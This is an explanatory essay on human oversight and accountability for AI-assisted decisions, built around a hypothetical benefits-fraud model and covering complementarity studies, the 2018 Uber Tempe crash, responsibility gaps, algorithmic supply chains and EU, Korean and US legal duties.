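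The second half of the Google DeepMind study comes close to testing this idea. Jain and colleagues gave raters ten versions of the AI's help, with different combinations of search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Versions that included verdicts and confidence led people to rely on the AI too much. On the sentences the AI had handed over to them, showing only the search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy of the raters and the AI rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

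As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them towards an answer began to do harm. If an office tested such a screen on new staff, the result might no longer hold for the same people a few months later.

Hiding the AI's preference is not always enough to help people avoid its mistakes. Shi and colleagues gave some raters up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the AI's ranking. When the answer the AI ranked first was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list rarely picked the right one, doing so 11% of the time on questions about deception. Perhaps the AI wrote a more convincing rationale for the answer it preferred.

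Other raters worked with an AI that split each question into smaller ones and was supposed to leave the uncertain ones to them. In practice, it left them very few. On questions about different cultures, it filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions, so the raters mostly reviewed its work.

| Share of questions that people got right | Alone | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong (three possible answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
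| Questions that Gemini got wrong (smaller questions) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With assistance, people did 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points better on questions that the models got right. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but they became less useful as a check on the AI. The researchers did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect. On the factual questions, the assistants also could not search the web, while the models they were compared with could.

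### Staying ready to take over

Taking over when the AI fails is the least demanding of Gaube and colleagues' three levels of oversight, but even that requires a person to know what is going on. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, calls this situation awareness and divides it into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

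Suppose a payroll company starts reporting wages monthly instead of weekly, and the number of flags in one district doubles. A caseworker with good situation awareness notices the jump, realises that the new format caused it, and foresees that Friday's payment run will stop hundreds of honest claims. If she only notices the jump, she may conclude that fraud is rising.

Endsley distinguishes two kinds of information that could help. Transparency, in her narrower sense, lets a person see what the system is doing and is about to do while there is time to act. Explainability provides the reasons for something the system has already done and helps the person build an understanding of how it works. An explanation of one flag would probably mention undeclared wages but reveal nothing about the payroll company. A chart of flags by employer would reveal the problem much sooner.

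Researchers who design robots and software to work in teams with people make similar demands. The system should be observable, so that others can see its state and intentions, predictable enough for them to plan around, and directable, so that they can change what it does. In the benefits office, the chart would make the model more observable, and advance notice of Friday's stopped payments would make it more predictable. It would be directable if the caseworker could suspend all flags based on that company's records; otherwise, she could see that payments were about to be stopped by mistake but couldn't prevent it.

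These design principles come without a measure of how many errors they prevent. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, looked at how overseeing an AI feels. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

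Workshop participants preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear account of their own responsibilities, some insight into how the AI arrived at grades, a meaningful role in the work and contact with other overseers. The workshops did not establish whether these things would help people catch more wrong grades, but an overseer who finds the job pointless is unlikely to keep doing it well.

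### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, which match the caseworker, the analyst and the compliance officer in the benefits office:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm.
- Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

Each layer runs through the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and passes on what it can't deal with itself.

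The payroll fault shows why the office needs more than the first layer. Suppose 10% of flags are normally wrong, and the new format raises this to 16%. A caseworker who investigates 50 flags a month would find about eight wrong ones instead of five. But even without the fault, she would find eight or more in about one month in eight, so she has little reason to suspect a problem. An analyst with results from 2,000 investigated flags would count about 320 wrong ones instead of 200, an increase that would almost never happen by chance.

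The analyst can count these errors only if caseworkers investigate the flags properly and record what they find. If they confirm every flag without checking, the model will appear perfect in the records. Systemic oversight can therefore make up for what one person cannot see, but only if caseworkers examine the individual cases.

More layers of oversight can also lead everyone to rely on someone else. When Gaube and colleagues applied their scheme, on paper, to a hiring process, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They also tried the scheme in air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and report that it helped clarify who should do what. None of these exercises tested whether layered oversight reduces harm.

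The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a talk by Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University about users outside any official layer who investigate and publicise harms that formal audits have missed. In the benefits office, these would be the claimants, who know at once that a flag is wrong because they know when they left their jobs.

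### What a good score is evidence of

Suppose the office has tried one of these arrangements and beaten both the caseworker and the model. Ferrario and colleagues doubt that this should count as the gold standard it has become, and raise four objections:

- The idea has no settled theory behind it. Researchers can say that people and AI make different errors, but not by what mechanism a pair should combine its judgements.
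- The score looks backwards. The office can calculate it only after it knows the right answers, so the score can't tell a caseworker whom to believe about the claim in front of her. It may also stop being valid when the model or the staff change.
- It measures only relative accuracy. A person who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time achieve complementarity if they reach 50% together. The overall score can also hide a group of claimants for whom the team does worse.
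- It ignores how large the gain was and what it cost.

The second objection applies to every accuracy score, but people don't stop testing models because of it. The third and fourth are harder to answer, because an office could satisfy the definition and still have a bad or very expensive procedure.

They propose treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a person and an AI, working together in a fixed way, form a reliable process. This extends the reliabilist view that Durán earlier defended for AI systems alone. Other evidence would include error rates for different groups, whether the model was built to predict the right thing, and whether the office trains its staff, audits results and retests after updates. Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A person who always followed an AI that never made a mistake would be part of a perfectly reliable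 process, even though no team could beat that AI.

For the cost, they propose a simple formula:

net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost

The reduction is relative to the better member's error when working alone, and λ is the reduction in error that the organisation demands for each unit of cost. In the deferral example, the caseworker reduced the errors in 100 claims from 20 to 15. If each of her 25 claims takes an hour, the office spends five hours for every error it avoids. An office that demands one avoided error for every ten hours of work has λ = 0.1 and a net gain of 5 − 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. One that demands an avoided error for every three hours has a net loss of about 3.3, so it would let the model decide alone.

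Experiments cannot determine λ, because it depends on how much staff time the office thinks it should spend to keep one honest claimant from losing her rent money. Ferrario and colleagues suggest setting it through existing policy, analogy with similar cases or deliberation. They also leave open how much weight each kind of evidence should carry, so an office with a poor error rate could point to its excellent training programme and call the whole process reliable, unless someone outside the office could question the claim.

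## Who answers when a joint decision goes wrong?

Suppose the caseworker in the benefits office confirms the score of 91 without phoning anyone. The office stops the woman's payment, and she falls behind with her rent before somebody discovers that her former employer kept reporting wages after she left. The caseworker says she followed the model. Her manager says a trained caseworker checked the claim. The supplier says its model is only advisory, and the employer did not know its payroll reports could stop anybody's benefit.

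All of this may be true, and the woman would still have nobody to answer her.

### More than a model and an overseer

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues warn against judging a model apart from the setting in which people use it, a mistake they call the framing trap. A risk score might be equally accurate for two groups of defendants and still lead to unequal detention because judges follow it more readily for one group. Anyone who examined only the score would miss this. Selbst and colleagues want people to examine the sociotechnical system, the people, tools, rules and organisation that together produce a decision.

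If the manager had shared the caseworker's 30 daily flags among five people, the same caseworker using the same model would have had time to phone the employer. The staffing decision therefore helped cause the error, but testing the model or the caseworker's competence would not reveal this.

*Computer Says No* (2021) cites a review by Maranke Wieringa that describes algorithmic accountability as "a networked account for a socio-technical algorithmic system". Several people have to explain and justify what they did at different stages of the system's life. Sharing accountability this widely makes it easy for individuals to avoid it. "Everyone contributed" is a poor answer to a tribunal, so somebody still has to work out who is answerable for which part.

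### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators whose control panel had misled them about an open valve.

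A fatal crash in 2018 is a good test of her idea. One night in March, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, whom WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* names as the operator, sat in the driver's seat to monitor it and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. These timings come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

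| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Changes the classification several times, ignoring her earlier positions each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back hard braking for one second | Still looking down |
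| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Does not brake hard, because braking can no longer prevent the crash | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | No emergency braking | Starts to steer left |

Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash. It concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system.

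But the investigators also found that Uber had removed or neglected several protections. The system could not anticipate pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally encountered them. Engineers had added the one-second delay so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. They had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, and Volvo's simulations suggested that it might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators.

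The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019).

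Vasquez was the only person convicted in the criminal case. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez could have stopped the car, and she chose to have a show playing. In the final seconds she had more control than anyone else. However, she had no say in the delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the missing second operator. The NTSB does not assign fault or guilt when it names a "probable cause". Its findings identified causes well beyond Vasquez's conduct, but the criminal case punished only her.

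It is better to decide such cases by asking whether an ordinary person could stay careful through months of uneventful shifts than by asking whether a careful person in the same seat could have prevented the harm. A careful person in Vasquez's seat could have prevented it at that moment. But the NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they become worse at it as failures become rarer. Uber had good reason to expect that some of its operators would not stay careful.

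The caseworker has a stronger defence than Vasquez. The caseworker has only about 80 seconds for most of her claims, so she would not have had time to phone the employer even if she had paid perfect attention.

Punishing Vasquez also couldn't have repaired the system, because only Uber could change it. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention as they drove and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also set its own system to brake in an emergency even if that would only soften the impact.

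### The responsibility gap

A crumple zone puts blame on the wrong person, or too much of it on one person. Some philosophers worry about cases in which nobody deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias started this debate in 2004 by arguing that the people who build and use machines that learn cannot fully control or predict what the machines will do. Responsibility ordinarily depends on both control and prediction, so he called the result a responsibility gap.

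Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) review several views of who is responsible in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*. Some philosophers regard even a learning system as a tool, and so attribute its behaviour to the decisions of its designers and users. Sven Nyholm treats people and machines as collaborators, with the people responsible because they start, supervise and manage the work. Others would hold the system itself responsible, at least in a limited sense, but critics object that punishing something that cannot suffer is meaningless.

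Deborah Johnson argues that such gaps come from people's choices and not from the technology. This seems right for the benefits office. Even if nobody intended the fraud model to penalise people who move house, the office could have discovered the problem with a simple test before using the model, so it can't avoid blame by saying it didn't know.

A harder case is a fault that careful testing would not have revealed. Champagne and Tonkens, writing about automated weapons, suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the system does. Some makers of self-driving cars have made a similar pledge about accidents. Such a commitment would give an injured person somebody to hold to account. However, an organisation could pay a senior person to take the blame while everyone else carried on as before, which would make that person a moral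 crumple zone.

### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

Another reply is to build and organise systems so that the gap doesn't arise. This relies on the idea of meaningful human control, which came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on the subject. Nearly everyone supports the idea, but there is still no agreed definition.

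Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical basis in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person owns. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for an automated system:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the moral reasons that the relevant people have for acting one way or another in the circumstances.
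- *Tracing*: its behaviour leads back to at least one person who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who accepts responsibility for them.

Neither condition requires constant human control. A system could meet both without any supervision if it is well designed, and having an overseer does not guarantee that a badly designed system will meet either.

Tracking in the benefits office first requires somebody to judge which reasons count. Suppose the office decides that nobody should come under suspicion for fleeing a violent partner. A technical explanation can then show whether the model is consistent with that decision. The points table scores every move the same way, so it does not track this reason. The office as a whole might still track it if a caseworker asks every flagged claimant why she moved and has the power to act on the answer.

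Tracing responsibility to a person requires explanation, because nobody can take informed responsibility for a system without knowing roughly how it behaves. Feature attributions, error rates and test results all help. But the person must also be able to judge what a month without payment does to a household and be willing to answer for it, and an explanation can't make them willing.

The office may find that nobody meets the tracing condition. The caseworker understands the claimants but not the model. The supplier's engineer understands the model but doesn't know that a caseworker spends 80 seconds on most flags. The manager who signed the contract understands neither very well. To meet the condition, the office would have to give one person enough information about both and enough authority to suspend the system.

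In Tempe, by contrast, tracing leads to too many people. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge of the driving system as a factor, so Vasquez presumably understood her job. The engineers who delayed the braking and the managers who removed the second operator understood their own decisions too. The theory helps identify all of them but doesn't divide the responsibility among them. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory that people can act on. People could easily mistake a signature on a form for acceptance of responsibility.

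### How an explanation can move the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations produced by a separate method after a decision can make it harder to trace that decision back to people, when they should make it easier.

We usually blame those who seem to have acted for bad reasons. An explanation looks like a list of reasons, so it may make an algorithm seem like someone who considered the case and decided. The claimant might then be angry with the software instead of the people who chose to use it, even though the software cannot compensate her or change the office's policy.

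Explanations can also wrongly shift blame to the person affected. A counterfactual explanation that one fewer late filing would have spared a claimant a review implies that she was in control and has only herself to blame. But if a clerk had wrongly stamped one filing as late, the explanation would make the office's mistake look like hers.

Lima and colleagues discuss users such as the caseworker only briefly. Users can shift blame onto the people affected, and may also take the blame for designers because users are closest to the harm, much as in Elish's crumple zone.

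Lima and colleagues argue that explanations could increase the blame people place on an AI system, but they don't test this in an experiment. The studies they cite found, for example, that people blame an AI for a bail decision about as much as they blame a human judge. People blame such systems with or without an explanation, so these results don't establish that explanations increase the blame. An experiment could settle this by showing people the same harmful decision with and without an explanation.

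The worry about motives needs less evidence, because developers choose what the explanation contains and gain if others are blamed. Lima and colleagues still consider explainable systems necessary for responsible use, but they would prefer models that people can understand directly, tests of explanations on those who will receive them, and binding regulation that stops designers from escaping responsibility. The office could start by changing its letters. A letter saying that the system found a discrepancy doesn't tell the claimant whom to contact. The letter should name the official who stopped the payment, identify the record that official relied on and explain how to correct it.

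### Blame along the supply chain

So far, the office in this example has had one supplier. More realistically, that supplier might rent computing power from a cloud company, use another firm's language model to summarise claimants' letters, and get wage records through a payroll company.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum pointed out that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for software because many people help to make it. This is known as the problem of many hands. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem is now worse because the contributors belong to separate organisations, each of which keeps control of its own part and can change it at any time. Even a home thermostat may depend on a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that others own.

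Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each organisation can see. An organisation usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies those deal with, but little beyond that. The benefits office may never learn whose language model summarised the letters, and the company that made the model may not know that anyone uses it to investigate fraud.

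This weakens the risk assessments that many proposals for regulating AI depend on. Assessing risk well requires knowing how the system was built and how it is used, and often nobody knows both. The supplier could honestly report that its model had passed its tests, and the office that a caseworker reviews every flag, but neither report would show that the model makes mistakes nobody can catch in 80 seconds.

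Language models add another hidden layer, because a company can give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the model receives along with whatever a user types. Several companies in a chain may each add their own. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company can see only its own instructions, although the combination shapes the output. If the supplier had told the model to treat vague dates as suspicious, the caseworker would see a summary that expressed suspicion without seeing the instruction behind it.

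Secrecy is not the only obstacle. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a company may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks appear only when several companies' products interact. It proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. For the woman with the wrong payroll record, this might give the following result:

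| Party | What it contributed | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Reported wages for two months too long | Corrected the leaving date |
| Supplier | Turned the mismatch into a score of 91 | Shown the dates behind the score |
| Manager | Gave one caseworker 30 flags a day | Hired more staff or had the office review fewer claims |
| Caseworker | Confirmed the flag | Phoned the employer, if she had had time |

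The employer made the original mistake but couldn't have known that it would cost anyone her rent money. The manager had nothing to do with the payroll record but could have prevented many such errors at once. The four criteria therefore point to different people, and the proposal does not settle how to weigh them. Since an important purpose of accountability is to keep the harm from recurring, the power to prevent it should probably count most.

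Contracts often push responsibility onto customers. Cobbe and colleagues describe how large providers offer take-it-or-leave-it terms that deny liability for what happens when customers use the service, while reserving the provider's right to change or withdraw it. A city office has little power to renegotiate these terms. Providers could check who their customers are and what they plan to do, as banks do, but this would reveal only one or two steps of the supply chain. Outsiders also know little about the chain, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes the evidence on who supplies whom as relatively underdeveloped.

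In *Accountable AI*, Constantino (2025) starts from a simpler division between developers, who build a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Developers must make a system that people can oversee, and deployers must have capable people who oversee it. Oversight fails if either part is missing, for example if the system has no stop button or nobody has the job of pressing it. Constantino reads the EU AI Act's provisions on oversight as a joint duty of this kind, although others think that one of the main provisions binds only developers.

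Constantino recognises that each side may blame the other. If the developer left out the means of oversight, the deployer could plausibly deny responsibility for failing to oversee the system. His scheme also puts developers, importers and manufacturers in one category, which hides much of the chain that Cobbe and colleagues describe. Still, the scheme gives the office a practical starting point. Before signing a contract, the office can ask what its staff will need to catch errors, and refuse to buy a system that doesn't provide it.

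### Reviewing the process instead of the model

When English courts review an official's decision, they examine how she reached it and don't usually ask whether it was the best one. They check whether she considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, got her facts right, and made the decision herself rather than handing it to somebody else. Officials have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions.

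Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, apply this approach to algorithms. They propose that organisations make the whole process reviewable by keeping suitable records at four stages:

- Commissioning: why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it foresaw and what it bought.
- Model building: where the data came from, which inputs the developers chose and how they tested the result.
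- Decision-making: what went into the model, what came out, what staff did with it and what followed.
- Investigation: what audits found, what the organisation disclosed and what it changed.

A reviewer could use these records to find the fault in the woman's case without knowing how the model works. The records would show that the office treated the employer's report as fact, nobody checked the leaving date, and the caseworker confirmed the flag after 80 seconds.

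The last item exists only if the office records what people actually did. Its manual may well promise a full investigation of every flag, but daily work often departs from written procedure, which is why Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of actual events. They also identify unintended secrecy, which they call unwitting opacity. Organisations often fail to record a human decision, such as how many flags to give each caseworker, because nobody thinks it might matter later.

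Recording everything could give a tribunal more computer logs than it could review, and the office would hold a great deal of sensitive information about people who had done nothing wrong. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records to be accurate, proportionate, relevant to the people who may ask for an account, and easy for those people to understand.

Reviewable decisions can still require technical explanation. If a claimant suspects that the model penalised her for moving house, a log of her inputs will show that the model received her address history, but not how that history affected the result. Someone would have to explain or test the model to find out. Records also have no effect unless someone has the power to act on them, as Robodebt's unpublished tribunal decisions showed.

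*Accountability Capture* (2025), a study based on a survey of organisations, examines how the demand for records can also change the work. If auditors count completed case notes, a caseworker who has 80 seconds may spend all of them writing a note.

### Four accounts of one stopped payment

Different forums need different information about the same decision. The table below applies this idea to the woman's stopped payment.

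| Who asks | What needs a technical explanation | What a person must justify | Which record can prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Which facts about her raised the score, and where they came from | Why the office stopped her payment, naming the wages, the weeks and the rule | The decision letter and the payroll entry behind it, with its source and date |
| Manager | How often flags prove wrong, and whether this changed after an update | Why the caseworker confirmed this flag without phoning anyone | The case log, showing what she opened, whom she contacted and how long she spent |
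| Court | What information the model used, and how its score entered the decision | Why the decision was lawful, and why the official relied on an unchecked report | The inputs and score as they stood that day, the caseworker's notes and any legal advice that the court may see |
| Regulator | How the supplier built and tested the model, and how its errors differ between groups | Why the office bought it, set the threshold at 80 and kept using it | The contract, risk assessment, test results, audits and a list of later changes |

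A detailed feature attribution would help with parts of the second column but could not fill the third. Even a sincere caseworker who could explain her reasoning to the claimant couldn't tell the regulator how the supplier tested the model. The office's contract also has to guarantee access to the supplier's records, because the office may have no right to demand them after something goes wrong.

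The manager is a forum when questioning the caseworker, but has to answer to the court and the regulator. The same case log serves in both situations. If it shows that the caseworker spent 80 seconds on the claim, the manager may ask her why she didn't take longer. The court can then ask the manager why the caseworker had 30 claims to deal with that day.

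## What does the law require of oversight and of explanation?

If the benefits office were in the European Union, the law would require it to give some of these answers. Two laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers organisations that process personal data. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers AI systems and the organisations that sell and use them.

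The AI Act puts its strictest duties on two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists the first group by purpose, including systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider (here, the supplier of the fraud model) and the organisation that uses it the deployer (here, the benefits office).

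### How the AI Act's duties depend on one another

According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 13*, the supplier must make a system transparent enough for deployers, such as the office, to understand its output and use it appropriately, and must provide clear instructions. The full wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*, requires enough transparency for the supplier and the deployer to meet their other duties. It doesn't prescribe a particular kind of explanation, so a supplier could publish a points table or sell an opaque model with attributions and error rates.

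The supplier must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, the design must enable overseers to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
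- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

This list mostly covers what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. It does little to help an overseer who is exhausted or whose manager is pressing them to clear the queue by a deadline.

Those problems are mainly the deployer's responsibility. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the office to follow the supplier's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Paragraph 3 leaves the office free to organise its own staff and resources for this. These paragraphs don't limit how many flags one caseworker may receive, although a court could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time.

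Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the claimant herself has a right to an explanation from the office if it bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply to systems for critical infrastructure, and other laws can restrict it further.

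| Article | Who owes the duty | To whom | What the duty needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, information | Supplier | Office | Enough knowledge of how the office will use the model |
| 14, design for oversight | Supplier | Office and its overseers | Staff with the time and authority to use the controls |
| 26, competent overseers | Office | The Act names nobody in particular | Controls and instructions that work |
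| 86, explanation | Office | Claimant | Information from the supplier and from the caseworker |

If the supplier provides only a score, the caseworker cannot interpret it and the office cannot properly explain the score's role to the claimant. A design with an excellent display may satisfy Article 14 and still achieve nothing if the caseworker has 80 seconds for each claim. In both cases the claimant's right under Article 86 is against the office, so a regulator would have to pursue the supplier.

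The phrase "main elements of the decision" also gives the office some discretion over how much to explain. It could tell the woman only that an AI system flagged her claim because of undeclared income, which wouldn't help her find the payroll error. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for explanations that enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the office would have to name the employer and the weeks in dispute.

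### When the duties begin

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing the technical standards that would help companies comply and in setting up national authorities.

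| What applies | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for systems on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Article 86 | Not postponed, so apparently 2 August 2026 |

The third row matters to the benefits office because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before its high-risk rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, so an office that started using a fraud model in November 2027 could run it until then without meeting these duties.

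Whether Article 86 applies yet is less clear. It is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus doesn't postpone it. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual on the Austrian social affairs ministry's website, gave its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed most of the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The exemption for older systems also covers nearly the whole Act, apart from its prohibitions. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 as the starting date for the rules on Annex III systems and doesn't mention Article 86. A claimant who relied on Article 86 today might well lose, and would be safer using the GDPR.

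### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

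An organisation could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by asking an employee to approve each output. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21).

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

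The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, people could be left without an explanation of their score, because the duty to explain it would fall on the lender when only SCHUFA could do so.

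The same reasoning could make the benefits office's supplier responsible for an automated decision if caseworkers confirm nearly every flag. The Court set no threshold for the rate of agreement, and a high rate alone is poor evidence that reviewers aren't deciding for themselves, because even careful reviewers will usually agree with an accurate model. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. To judge whether the officers were really deciding, a court would want to know what else they looked at and how long they took.

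Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 similarly require that human involvement be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EDPS goes further in its September 2025 paper on human oversight, suggesting that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume the process is automated and apply safeguards accordingly. The paper offers this as practical advice and expressly avoids interpreting the law.

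### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough.

The Court ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed with different personal data.

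The words "actually applied" in effect require faithful explanations. If the benefits office had a language model write a plausible rationale for a score, that rationale would qualify only if it matched what the fraud model did. The Court's suggestion about different data resembles a counterfactual explanation. The office could still choose which change in the data to mention, unless a data protection authority required it to report the effect of every input.

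Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a company's trade secrets. The Court held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance with such a rule. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which can scrutinize it even if the customer never sees all of it. The authority or court then weighs the customer's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy and decides how much the customer may see.

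A claimant may lose the GDPR right to an explanation of the score if a person genuinely reviews the case. If the caseworker phones the employer and makes up her own mind, the decision is probably not "solely" automated. Article 86 of the AI Act would help the claimant here, because it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. It applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. An opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect, because it gives way to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. That may be true for automated credit refusals, but Article 86 may matter more in most public offices, where staff at least nominally make the decision.

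### South Korea's duties on businesses

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers oversight and explanation in the same article. Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as lending, hiring and public services, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also have a plan for explaining its results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to develop it, as far as technically feasible.

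The qualification about feasibility could excuse businesses from explaining much about the most opaque systems. The law is also lenient about penalties. A business that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won (around US$20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

The Korean law distinguishes businesses that provide AI products and services from their users. Korean civil society groups have objected that a hospital or employer may count as a user, and so have no duty to supervise the system it uses on patients or applicants. The EU's Article 26 avoids this problem by placing duties directly on the deployer.

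### A US rule that links the two safeguards

In the United States, software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when treating a patient.

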